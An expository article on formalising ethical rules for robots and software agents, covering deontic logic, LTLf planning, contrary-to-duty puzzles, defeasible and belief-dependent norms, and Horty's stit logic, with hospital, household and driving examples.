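# Formal ethical rules for autonomous agents: deontic logic, norms and ethical planning

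## What a formal ethical rule is and what a planner does with it

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build machines that can work out which action is ethically best and take it. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) divides the field's methods into top-down ones, which give a machine an ethical theory to follow, and bottom-up ones, which let the machine learn from cases. Formal ethical rules are mostly top-down. Such a rule is a sentence in an artificial language with a fixed grammar and meaning, so a program can determine whether a course of action obeys it. The agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, has to choose a whole sequence of actions, because an action that is harmless by itself, such as opening a door, can be wrong if nobody shuts the door afterwards.

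### States, plans and policies

Suppose a household robot has to bring in a parcel from the doorstep in winter. Three propositions describe the relevant facts: *cold* (the weather is cold), *ajar* (the front door is open) and *parcel* (the parcel is indoors). A **state** is the set of propositions that are true at a given moment, so three propositions allow 2³ = 8 states.

An **action** changes the state. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes an action by two conditions for each proposition, one under which the action makes it true and one under which the action makes it false. If neither condition holds, or both do, the proposition keeps its value. For the robot, *open* makes *ajar* true, *close* makes it false, and *fetch* makes *parcel* true if the door is already open. No action affects *cold*.

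A **plan** is a finite sequence of actions, such as *open, fetch, close*. If the agent knows the starting state and every action has a single outcome, the plan produces exactly one **history**, the sequence of states and actions that results from carrying it out:

| Time | Action just taken | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | cold |
| 1 | open | cold, ajar |
| 2 | fetch | cold, ajar, parcel |
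| 3 | close | cold, parcel |

A **goal** is a condition that the planner has to bring about. In classical planning it describes the final state (here, the parcel is indoors), and the planner searches for any sequence of actions that reaches it. Many ethical rules concern what happens along the way, which the goal does not cover, so a planner that respects them has to test whole histories.

Suppose the door sometimes sticks, so that *open* works only nine times in ten. A **Markov decision process** (MDP) represents this by giving, for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state *s′*. Most MDPs also attach a numerical reward to each step, and the planner maximises the expected total. The fixed plan above now fails one time in ten, since *fetch* has no effect while the door is shut. A **policy** is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state,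 or after each history, so it can have the agent try again after a failure. For example, the agent can try *open* while the door is shut and the parcel is outside, *fetch* once the door is open, and *close* once the parcel is in. If the attempts to open the door are independent, three in a row fail only one time in a thousand.

But one policy can produce many histories, and some may obey a rule that others break. The designer then has to ask how likely the policy is to obey the rule, or whether every possible history obeys it. The second question makes sense even without probabilities. *Nondeterministic* planning domains, such as the one that *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) defines, list the environment's possible reactions to each action but not their probabilities.

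### The operators

The rules use operators from two families of logic. Deontic logic has operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for the order of events: next (X), until (U), eventually (F) and always (G). The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| Operator | Reading | Rule in words | Rule in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
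| O | it is obligatory that | The robot must tell the resident about the breakage | O told |
| P | it is permitted that | The robot may enter the kitchen | P kitchen |
| F (deontic) | it is forbidden that | The robot must not share camera footage | F shared |
| X | in the next state | In cold weather, shut an outside door straight after opening it | G((cold ∧ ajar) → X¬ajar) |
| U | holds until | Stay out of the bedroom until the resident answers | ¬bedroom U answered |
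| F (temporal) | at some point from now on | If something breaks, the resident gets to hear of it | G(broken → F told) |
| G | in every state from now on | Never injure anyone | G¬injured |

The operator F has different meanings in deontic and temporal logic. "F shared" bans the robot from sharing its footage in the deontic reading, but in the temporal reading it means that the robot shares the footage sooner or later, and a planner given it as a goal would look for a way to do so. Writing the prohibition as O¬shared avoids this ambiguity without changing the meaning, because the deontic operators can be defined in terms of one another. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Deontic Logic* (1951, revised 1957), started from permission and defined an act as forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's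 *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation, as is now more common, so that P*p* abbreviates ¬O¬*p*. Being permitted is also weaker than being optional. An obligatory act is permitted too, whereas an optional act is one that the agent may either perform or leave undone, such as smoking in von Wright's smoking compartment.

In temporal logic, X and U are enough to define the other operators. F*φ*, defined as true U *φ*, means that *φ* holds at some point, with no condition on the states before it. G*φ*, defined as ¬F¬*φ*, means that ¬*φ* never occurs. LTL was originally a logic of infinite sequences, but plans end, so planners mostly use LTLf, which interprets the same operators over finite sequences. "Eventually" then means by the last state of the history, and a robot that has not reported the breakage by then has broken the rule. Over an infinite run, no finite log could show that violation.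 In LTLf, "always eventually charged" (GF charged) requires only that the robot be charged in the final state. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), warn that LTLf is less expressive than it looks and propose a richer logic, LDLf, that requires essentially no extra computation.

Grandi and colleagues give the door rule in words as an example of a complex temporal value. The plan *open, fetch, close* violates it because the weather is cold and the door open at time 1, and the door is still open at time 2. Fetching requires an open door and leaves it open, so any plan that brings in the parcel has two open-door states in a row. Grandi and colleagues call a situation in which no plan satisfies all the agent's values a *moral conflict*. This one comes from the way the designer modelled the house. If the model included an action that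 steps through the doorway and pulls the door shut in one move, the robot could bring in the parcel and obey the rule. Changing a single operator in the rule, from X to F, would also let the original plan pass, since the door closes at time 3, but that may no longer be the rule the resident wanted.

Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. In LTLf, X*φ* is false in the last state for every *φ*, because there is no next state. A robot that opens the door and then stops therefore breaks the rule in the table. If the designer had written ¬X ajar instead of X¬ajar, which looks like the same condition, the robot could stop there and comply. Similarly, the "until" formula ¬bedroom U answered requires the resident to answer at some point, so if the resident is out, a robot that waits in the corridor violates it. To express the intended rule, the designer must also allow the robot to comply by never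 entering the bedroom, which gives (¬bedroom U answered) ∨ G¬bedroom.

### Norms, values, actions and outcomes

The deontic formula O¬injured can be true even when somebody gets injured, because the duty still holds and the robot has violated it. The temporal formula G¬injured is false of any history in which somebody gets injured. A temporal formula has no operator for "ought", and it becomes a standard of conduct only because a designer requires histories to satisfy it.

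Norms and values differ in the same way. A **norm** is a rule that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, possibly under a condition. A **value** is something a plan should promote or respect, and in the planning literature it is a formula that a plan satisfies or violates. Grandi and colleagues count both "do not harm humans" and "do not leave doors open" as values. The robot's goals, such as F parcel, have the same logical form as values and differ only in their role. Grandi and colleagues treat goals and values as competing motives, and the designer decides which prevails.

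Obligations and prohibitions are often easy to translate into values, but permissions are harder. No plan can violate "the robot may enter the kitchen", so this permission can't be used to test plans. It limits other norms, for example by making an exception to a general ban on entering rooms. A designer who uses only values has to write that exception into the formula for the ban.

Rules also differ in whether they apply to actions or to outcomes. If the resident opens the door, the robot has not broken the rule "do not open the door", but the rule "the door must not be open" has been broken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane can meet an obligation not to light a candle by refraining, but an obligation to bring it about that the candle is not lit may require her to lock it away from everyone else. Von Wright applied deontic operators to kinds of act, such as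 theft or smoking, while later standard systems apply them to propositions.

A temporal planner usually has only propositions, so a rule about an action needs a proposition that the action makes true. Grandi and colleagues describe a hospital delivery robot with an air-horn for clearing its way. Sounding the horn makes the proposition *annoyed* true, and the robot's value is G¬annoyed, which means that *annoyed* is never true. This turns the rule about the horn into a rule about states, and it works only if every annoying action makes *annoyed* true.

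Outcome rules can be further divided by which states they cover. Deontic logicians distinguish goal norms, which concern the states an action ends in, from process norms, which also concern the states it passes through. A robot that drags a wet parcel across the carpet and then cleans the carpet meets a goal norm requiring clean carpets but violates the corresponding process norm.

### Two lines of work

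Scholars in the Islamic world had noticed by the tenth century that obligation and permission relate to each other much as necessity and possibility do, and Ernst Mally published a symbolic treatment in 1926. Work on deontic logic has been published every year since von Wright's 1951 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. Computer scientists later borrowed the logic's operators for software agents. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) surveys six executable languages and uses one of them, IMPACT, as its example of an agent language with deontic operators.

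Work on robots followed in the same decade. Tom Powers asked whether deontic logic, together with a logic of default rules, could capture Kant's categorical imperative, but Dyoub and colleagues note that the proposal stayed abstract. Another group encoded a deontic logic in Athena, a theorem-proving system, and tried it on a hospital case. One action would end a patient's life support to secure organs for five other people, and another would delay a second patient's costly pain medication. The researchers formalised several candidate ethical codes, from harshly utilitarian to benevolent, and queried Athena about each to decide which should govern the agents. If the automated reasoning failed, the agents were to stop and ask a human.

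Temporal logic entered computing as a way to reason about the correctness of programs that run side by side. Pnueli (1977) reduced correctness to two notions, invariance (a property holds throughout the run) and eventuality, which correspond roughly to G and F. Planning researchers then adopted the logic. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza published "Planning for temporally extended goals" in 1998, and version 3 of PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, added constraints on whole trajectories.

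That line of research is still active. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) and *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) cite the 1998 paper. "Obligations" in the later title refers to a class of temporal properties, not to duties. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes LTL as widely used for agents' instructions, goals and safety constraints.

*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes the full process of turning a person's instruction into a policy. A translator turns the instruction into an LTLf formula. A compiler called FOND4LTLf then extends the planning problem so that satisfying the formula becomes an ordinary goal, a conjunction of propositions. An off-the-shelf planner solves the extended problem and returns a policy that allows for uncertain outcomes. The procedure is the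 same whether the formula expresses an errand or a moral rule, which is why temporal logic is attractive for ethical planning.

### What the designer has to decide

Writing a formal ethical rule starts with choosing a language. Deontic logic can express duties, acts that are merely permitted, and what an agent must do after a violation, but ordinary duties imply some unwelcome conclusions in its standard system. Temporal logic lacks those notions, but a planner can check whether a history satisfies a rule written in it.

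Dyoub and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that ethical rules are defaults, which allow exceptions. The door rule, for example, should not apply if the house is on fire. A designer can write each exception into the formula, but the formula gets long and is never complete. The alternative is to choose a logic in which a stronger rule blocks a weaker one. Neither approach helps when two rules apply and no plan satisfies both.

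For those cases the designer needs a way to compare imperfect plans. One option is to assign a number to each violation and add the numbers up. Another is to sort the values into priority levels, so that no amount of warmth in a hallway outweighs an injury. The choice determines whether many small wrongs can ever add up to a large one.

The last step is to check compliance, usually by *model checking*, which determines whether a model of the system satisfies a given formula. This is quick for one finished plan, and Grandi and colleagues prove that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Checking a policy takes more work because it has many possible histories. In both cases, the result applies only to the model. If the door sensor reads "shut" while the door is ajar, the robot may leave the door open even though the proof is valid, so somebody also has to monitor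 the robot while it runs.

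## Writing duties in deontic logic

Writing "the robot must tell the resident about the breakage" as O told is useful only if a program can work out what follows from it. Many attempts start from standard deontic logic (SDL), a small system that automated provers handle well. SDL works badly for conflicting duties and for duties that arise after somebody has done wrong. Several later logics are attempts to fix these faults.

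### Standard deontic logic

SDL adds the operator O to propositional logic. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give it three axioms, in which A and B stand for any formulas:

1. Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
2. O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional ought to hold and its first part ought to hold, then its second part ought to hold too.
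3. OA → ¬O¬A. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.

SDL also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives B from A and A → B. Necessitation derives OA from a proof of A. It applies only to what can be proved by logic alone, so a robot that sees an open door can't infer that the door ought to be open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* calls the third axiom "No Conflicts" and classifies SDL as the modal logic KD.

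The operator gets its meaning from possible worlds. A world is a complete assignment of truth values to the propositions, and a relation R links each world w to the worlds that are ideal relative to w. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, use the usual truth condition: OA is true at w if and only if A is true at every world v with R(w, v). Permission, PA, requires A to be true at only one such world. R must also be serial, meaning that it links every world to at least one ideal world. Otherwise, a world could have no ideal worlds. Every OA would then be true there because there would be no ideal world where A is false, and axiom 3 would fail.

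Suppose a robot has broken a vase and kept quiet. If the resident knows about the vase in every ideal world, O *told* is true even though *told* is false. If the robot enters the kitchen in some ideal worlds and stays out in others, entering is optional.

In SDL, whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. If A → B is a theorem, necessitation gives O(A → B), and axiom 2 then gives OA → OB. Alf Ross pointed out an odd result of this kind in 1944: the duty to mail a letter entails a duty to mail it or burn it. This causes little trouble as long as the original duty is kept too, since a robot that burns the letter still violates it. But a planner that used only the derived duty and looked for the easiest way to meet it might burn the letter.

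Conditional duties are harder to formalize, because SDL has two ways to write "if A, then B ought to hold". Furbach and colleagues prefer A → OB to O(A → B), because A and O(A → B) don't imply OB. A robot with the rule O(broken → told) can break a vase and still have no duty to report it, since the vase may be unbroken in every ideal world.

The form A → OB has its own defects. It is true whenever A is false, which Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give as a reason not to use it for conditional duties. As long as nothing is broken, "broken → O flooded" is just as true as "broken → O told". The form also works in only one direction. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, discuss the rule that a person under 21 ought not to drink beer. A barman who sees a guest under 21 can derive that the guest ought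 not to drink beer, but if he sees the beer first, he can derive nothing about the guest's age. Furbach and Schon had to add a second rule by hand, that anyone who drinks beer ought not to be under 21.

### Four codes for two hospital robots

Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to take only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. They used Athena to try out their logic on a hospital case. Robot R1 looks after H1, who is on life support, and robot R2 looks after H2, who needs a costly painkiller. The action *term* ends H1's life support without human authorisation, and the action *delay* holds back H2's painkiller.

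They used a logic that John Horty designed and Murakami axiomatised. Unlike SDL, it attaches each obligation to an agent. In the table, "ought(R1, term)" means "R1 ought to see to it that *term* happens"; "ought" is spelled out because O is already the name of one of the four candidate codes.

| Code | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ought(R1, term) | R1 must end life support |
| J* | (J* → J) ∧ (J* → ought(R2, delay)) | J, and R2 must delay the painkiller |
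| O | O → ought(R2, ¬delay) | R2 must not delay the painkiller |
| O* | (O* → O) ∧ (O* → ought(R1, ¬term)) | O, and R1 must not end life support |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, while O is closer to common sense. Bringsjord and colleagues also ranked the four possible outcomes, using symbols so as not to commit themselves to a utilitarian scale:

| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | delivers the painkiller | +!! (best) |
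| keeps life support on | delays the painkiller | − |
| ends life support | delivers the painkiller | −! |
| ends life support | delays the painkiller | −!! (worst) |

A duty doesn't make anything happen by itself, so the proof needs a premise that connects duties to conduct. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all *stringent* obligations. An obligation is stringent if the agent ought to see to it that it has that obligation, and the assumption is that ought(R, ought(R, A)) implies that R sees to it that A. Human overseers have to establish, with the help of an interactive reasoning system, that the obligations in the codes are stringent. The proof for O* is then short:

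1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* implies O, so O is in force too.
3. O implies ought(R2, ¬delay).
4. O* implies ought(R1, ¬term).
5. Both obligations are stringent, so R2 delivers the painkiller and R1 keeps life support on.
6. By the outcome rules, the result is +!!.

No such proof exists for the other three codes, but the reasons differ. If the robots obey J or J*, R1 ends life support and the best outcome is impossible. Under O, R2 delivers the painkiller and R1 has no instructions about life support, so the best outcome may occur by chance. Bringsjord and colleagues' query returns "no" in all three cases, so a designer has to ask further questions to learn whether a code is harmful or merely incomplete.

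The proof also assumes the ranking of outcomes. An overseer who thought that saving five people justified killing one could put +!! in the third row instead. An equally valid proof would then show that J and O together guarantee the "best" outcome.

Furbach and colleagues later rewrote the case in SDL and ran it on Hyper, a theorem prover for first-order logic. They translated the formulas into a description logic, a language for describing classes of objects, where OA becomes "everything this object is linked to belongs to A". Then they tested whether the rules, the code O* and the statement "an outcome other than +!! is permitted" could all be true together. Hyper proved that they could not, and further tests confirmed that J, J* and O were not enough to guarantee the best outcome. A short version, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), reports run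 times of 2.596 seconds for Hyper and 2.548 seconds for Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics. Translation took nearly all of Hyper's time, and the proof took 0.048 seconds.

Strictly, the result shows that +!! holds in every ideal world, although Furbach and colleagues describe it as showing that +!! will come to pass. In the actual world, R1 may still end life support, and in SDL this would only count as a violation of O*. The 2006 proof applies to the actual world because its premises include the assumption that the robots obey.

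### When duties conflict

Suppose the hospital activates J and O* at the same time, so that R1 ought to end life support and also ought not to. Axiom 3 excludes this combination, so the rules are now inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistency. Giving up axiom 3 is not enough to solve the problem. Let A be "R1 ends life support", and let B be any proposition whatever:

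1. OA (the duty under J)
2. O¬A (the duty under O*)
3. ¬A → (A → B) (a tautology)
4. O(¬A → (A → B)) (necessitation, from 3)
5. O¬A → O(A → B) (axiom 2, from 4)
6. O(A → B) (from 2 and 5)
7. OA → OB (axiom 2, from 6)
8. OB (from 1 and 7)

For example, B could be "R1 disconnects every patient on the ward". Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call the principle that allows this step deontic explosion, and they count a deontic logic as conflict-tolerant only if it lacks this principle. No ideal world can satisfy both duties. Without axiom 3, the set of ideal worlds may be empty, and then every proposition is true in all of them.

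Axiom 3 makes the consequences worse, because every formula becomes provable, including every permission. A robot that acts only when it can prove its action permissible could then prove any action permissible. The safeguard that Bringsjord and colleagues propose therefore works only if the ethical code is consistent.

Two duties can also conflict because of facts about the world. Suppose a household robot ought to be in the kitchen, where a pan is burning, and also ought to be in the hallway, where the resident has fallen. The formulas "O kitchen" and "O hallway" don't contradict each other. If the designer records only as a present fact that the robot is not in both places, the duties are consistent in SDL, and the robot is in both places at once in the ideal worlds. To prevent this, the designer has to state that the two locations exclude each other in every world. In Furbach and colleagues'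 description logic, such statements go in a component called the TBox, whose contents hold everywhere. But once the designer adds the statement, the two duties produce an explosion, which makes everything obligatory.

Engesser and Ciabattoni start from Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic, which avoids this by dropping axiom 2. Each world in a Chellas model has a list of sets of worlds, and OA is true at a world if the set of worlds where A holds is on its list. The A-worlds and the ¬A-worlds can both be on the list, so both duties can be in force without making everything obligatory. The empty set is never on the list, so no single duty can require the impossible. But duties no longer combine. A program can't derive from "O fetch" and "O close" that the robot ought to do both, and it can't derive "O close" from "O fetch" and "O(fetch → close)". Ross's letter remains a problem, because any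 set that contains a set on the list is also on the list.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Robots will often work with people who fail to do what they should. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their method makes no provision for this, and they illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In their hospital version, *s* means that Jones performs life-saving surgery, and *t* means that he tells the patient he is going to do so:

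1. Jones ought to perform the surgery: Os.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient: O(s → t).
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s → O¬t.
4. Jones doesn't perform the surgery: ¬s.

The third sentence is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that takes effect when another duty has been violated. The situation seems possible. But by axiom 2, the second sentence gives Os → Ot, which together with the first sentence gives Ot. The third and fourth sentences give O¬t. Jones therefore ought to tell the patient and ought not to, which contradicts axiom 3. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the fault must lie with the formalisation, with SDL or with people's intuition that the sentences are consistent.

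One response is to keep SDL and change the formalisation. Each of the two conditional sentences can have the O outside or inside, which makes four encodings:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Duty about telling | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(s → t) | ¬s → O¬t | Ot and O¬t | Contradiction |
| O(s → t) | O(¬s → ¬t) | Ot | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| s → Ot | ¬s → O¬t | O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
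| s → Ot | O(¬s → ¬t) | none | Sentences 2 and 3 are both redundant |

Furbach and colleagues examined the first three in a version about theft and punishment. The second is consistent but wrongly implies that Jones ought to announce an operation he is not going to perform. It also makes sentence 3 trivially true. If Jones operates in every ideal world, then "if he doesn't operate, he keeps quiet" is true in all of them, but so is "if he doesn't operate, he burns down the hospital".

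Furbach and colleagues favour the third encoding, which is consistent and produces the right duty. Sentence 2 is now true only because Jones doesn't operate, but it still applies in any case where he does. The ideal worlds are still strange. In the theft version, a person who steals ought not to have stolen and ought to be punished, so in every ideal world that person is punished without having stolen.

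Another response is to change the logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni review two families of alternatives. Preference-based deontic logics rank worlds from better to worse, so they can describe the best of the worlds in which Jones has already failed. But they handle *factual detachment* poorly. This is the step from a conditional duty and a true condition to an actual duty, which a robot needs in order to act. Input/output logics treat norms as rules that turn facts into duties, which makes detachment easy. Their constrained versions handle some conflicts and contrary-to-duty cases but can't express norms about other norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni also find both families weak on dilemmas and on norms that depend on beliefs.

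### Rules that give way to stronger rules

Defeasible deontic logic drops the requirement that rules hold without exception. A designer supplies four things:

- **Facts** describe the situation.
- **Strict rules**, with the arrow →, have conclusions that hold whenever their premises do.
- **Defeasible rules**, with the arrow ⇒, have conclusions that a conflicting rule can block. The arrow ⇒ₒ marks a defeasible rule whose conclusion is an obligation.
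- **A superiority relation**, with the symbol >, ranks conflicting rules in pairs.

To derive an obligation to do A, the reasoner needs a rule for A whose premises hold. Every rule for ¬A must also either have a premise that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule for A whose premises hold. For example, "r1: cold ⇒ₒ ¬ajar" requires the door to be shut when it is cold, and "r2: fire ⇒ₒ ajar" requires it to be open when there is a fire. If r2 is stronger than r1 (written r2 > r1), a robot must keep the door open when it is cold and there is a fire. A permission can block a ban in the same way.

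Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added the operator ⊗ in 2006 for contrary-to-duty cases. The rule "⇒ₒ A ⊗ B" makes A obligatory, and B becomes obligatory only if the duty to do A is in force and the agent has violated it. Chains can be longer, as in "deliver the medicine on time, or else deliver it late and notify a nurse, or else call a doctor". Chisholm's case needs one fact and two rules:

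- Fact: ¬s
- r3: ⇒ₒ s ⊗ ¬t
- r4: s ⇒ₒ t

Rule r3 has no premises and no rule opposes its first conclusion, so Jones ought to operate. He violates that duty by not operating, so the second part of r3 applies. Only r4 could require him to tell the patient, and its premise fails. Jones therefore ought not to tell the patient, and the logic yields no duty to tell him. If the fact were *s* instead, r3 would stop at its first part and r4 would require Jones to tell the patient. Neither case produces a contradiction.

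The encoding still fails when the patient refuses consent. If we add "r5: refused ⇒ₒ ¬s" with r5 > r3, Jones has a duty not to operate. He then violates nothing by leaving the patient alone, so the second part of r3 never takes effect, and no rule forbids him to tell the patient that he is about to operate. But sentence 3 covers this case too, because it applies whenever Jones doesn't operate, whether or not he should have. A separate rule, "¬s ⇒ₒ ¬t", translates sentence 3 better. The operator ⊗ is more suitable for duties that make sense only as amends, such as an apology or a fine.

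Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues show in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2013) that reasoning time in this logic grows only linearly with the size of the rule set. Later work also runs such rules on robots and learning agents. However, a new fact can cancel a duty, so earlier conclusions may need to be derived again. The rules also have simple conclusions, so the logic can't reason about a duty to do either of two things, as SDL can.

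Someone must also rank J and O*. If the hospital activates both without ranking them, the two rules about life support block each other. That prevents an explosion but leaves R1 with no duty either way. If its software allows anything that no rule forbids, R1 may end life support.

### Norms that depend on what an agent believes

All these duties depend on facts, but a robot has only its beliefs about them. Engesser and Ciabattoni's 2026 logic is *doxastic*, meaning that it can describe beliefs. The formula Bₐφ means that agent *a* believes φ, and B̂ₐφ means that *a* considers φ possible. Each agent's beliefs are consistent. An agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ, and an agent that doesn't believe φ believes that it doesn't.

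The deontic part is deliberately small. An obligation or prohibition can apply to a single proposition or to another norm, but not to a compound such as "mail or burn", which removes Ross's problem. The designer writes each conditional norm explicitly, as O(A | φ) or F(A | φ), where F means "forbidden". If φ is true, the unconditional duty OA or ban FA follows. This avoids the trouble with A → OB, which counts as a norm in the code whenever A is false. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. Before beliefs are added, reasoning in this part reduces to ordinary propositional logic.

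Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it and possibly a cyclist on its right. Let *r* be "the car moves right" and *c* be "there is a cyclist on the right". The norm F(r | Bₐc) forbids moving right only if the car believes that a cyclist is there. F(r | B̂ₐc) forbids it whenever the car can't rule out a cyclist. A car that can't see to its right has no belief either way, so only the second norm applies.

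An optimiser resolves conflicts between norms. Each norm has a positive whole-number weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations in the worst case its beliefs allow. Suppose the norm to move right for an emergency vehicle has weight 1, and the norm against moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. A car that doesn't know whether a cyclist is there will stay where it is, because staying violates the norm of weight 1, while moving might violate the norm of weight 2. It does so even when no cyclist is there and moving would violate neither norm.

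Engesser and Ciabattoni close this gap between the agent's best decision and the objectively best one by rewriting the norms. The car now has to move right only if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Staying put then violates no norm on either view. They prove that the two views always agree if three conditions hold: every decision is consistent with the facts and norms, the norms' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs are true. The proof also requires the agent to have settled beliefs about which norms exist. But the rewriting changes only what counts as a violation, so the ambulance is still stuck behind the car even when the lane is free.

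Chisholm's case is easy to express in this system. Give the duty to operate weight 10, the duty to tell the patient if Jones operates weight 1, and the ban on telling him if Jones doesn't operate weight 1. The possible courses of action then cost:

| Jones | tells the patient | says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| operates | 0 | 1 |
| doesn't operate | 11 | 10 |

Once Jones has failed to operate, silence carries the lower penalty, as it should. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that this holds for any positive weights, because violating two norms always carries a higher penalty than violating only one of them. They add that the weights need care when several norms interact. If the duty to tell the patient had weight 20 and the patient were unconscious, operating in silence would carry a penalty of 20 and not operating only 10, so a robot surgeon that minimised the penalty would let the patient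 die.

If the norms' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs and every decision is consistent, a program can quickly translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. Engesser and Ciabattoni had not yet implemented the translation or measured how it scales. Their language also can't express a duty to hold a belief, so "check for cyclists before turning" has to be written as a norm about an action, such as looking.

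### Finding a bad encoding

The obvious test is for consistency. Hyper took 1.749 seconds, including translation, to show that the theft version of Chisholm's first encoding is contradictory, given the fact that somebody had stolen. Without such a fact, the encoding passes the test. For example, Os, O(s → t) and ¬s → O¬t are consistent as long as Jones operates. A designer who checks only the rules before installing them will miss the contradiction, which will appear the first time somebody violates a duty. The remedy is to repeat the check for each duty with its violation added as a fact, and then for combinations of violations.

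Redundancy is another warning sign. To test whether a rule adds anything, Furbach and colleagues replace it with its negation and check consistency again. If the result is inconsistent, the rule already followed from the others. This test finds a redundant rule in the second encoding in the table of Chisholm's sentences, which passes the consistency test. The designer should run the redundancy test with and without the facts of the case, because a rule such as s → Ot is redundant only while Jones isn't operating.

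Defeasible rules need a different check, because a conflict between them yields no conclusion instead of a contradiction. The designer can list every pair of rules with opposite conclusions and neither ranked above the other, then check whether their premises could hold at the same time. For weighted norms, the designer can remove the best option from the table of penalties and see which one the agent would choose next.

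The published examples are small. The hospital case takes about a dozen formulas in SDL, and Chisholm's takes four. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a full ethical code, plus the knowledge a robot needs about its surroundings, to take up to four million formulas. Furbach and colleagues expect contradictions to be common in large collections of norms, so they propose combining deontic logic with defeasible rules.

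## Deriving duties from what an agent can bring about

In the logics described so far, a designer writes down the duties and a program works out what follows from them. In 2001 the philosopher John Horty proposed a logic in which the designer instead assigns values to possible futures, and the duties follow from those values and from what the agent can do. Bringsjord and colleagues took the obligation operator for their hospital robots from Horty's logic, but they still wrote the robots' duties by hand.

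### Moments, histories and choices

Horty's logic is one of the "seeing to it that" logics, or **stit** logics, which represent time as a tree. A point in the tree is a **moment**, and a complete branch is a **history**, usually infinite here. At each moment an agent chooses among actions, and each action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. If a car can either brake or swerve, every history through that moment belongs to exactly one of the two actions. The car's choice rules out some histories, and other drivers, the weather and the car's own later choices determine which of the remaining histories occurs.

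Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use two operators for agency. The formula stit(car, φ) is true if φ holds on every history that the car's current action leaves open. The deliberative version, dstit(car, φ), also requires φ to be false on some history through the moment. If a car on black ice will hit the barrier whatever it does, stit(car, crash) is true but dstit(car, crash) is false. With these operators, they can distinguish the claims that the car will change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to.

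### Dominance

In Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, every history has a numerical value. One action is at least as good as another if, for each combination of the other agents' actions at that moment, all its histories have at least as high a value as all the histories of the other action. An action *dominates* another if it is at least as good as the other, but the other is not at least as good as it. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it. The formula ought(car, φ) is true if every optimal action guarantees φ.

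Suppose a car is about to join a highway while another driver approaches in the lane it wants. The values are:

| Car's action | Other driver makes room | Other driver doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 5 | 1 |
| merge | 4 | 0 |

Waiting is better in both cases, so it dominates merging and the car ought to wait. If a successful merge were worth 6 instead of 4, each action would be better in one case, so neither would dominate and both would be optimal. The car's only duties would then be to bring about whatever both actions guarantee.

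Comparing the actions case by case makes sense only if the other driver's choice doesn't depend on the car's, but real drivers react. If this one makes room only for a car that has begun to merge, merging leads to 4 in the original table and waiting leads to 1. To represent a reaction, the designer has to place the other driver's choice after the car's. The values then range from 1 to 5 for waiting and from 0 to 4 for merging. Because these ranges overlap, neither action dominates and the duty to wait disappears.

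If the agent has finitely many actions, duties derived this way never contradict each other, because at least one action is optimal and no history can satisfy both φ and ¬φ. Ross's letter remains a problem, since a duty to mail the letter still implies a duty to mail or burn it: any action that guarantees the first also guarantees the second. Side effects also become duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, describe a car that is behind a slower one and can either stay in its lane or pull out into the oncoming lane. Staying has the higher value. If staying also limits the motor's energy consumption, the car ought to limit it, even if nobody considered energy when assigning the values.

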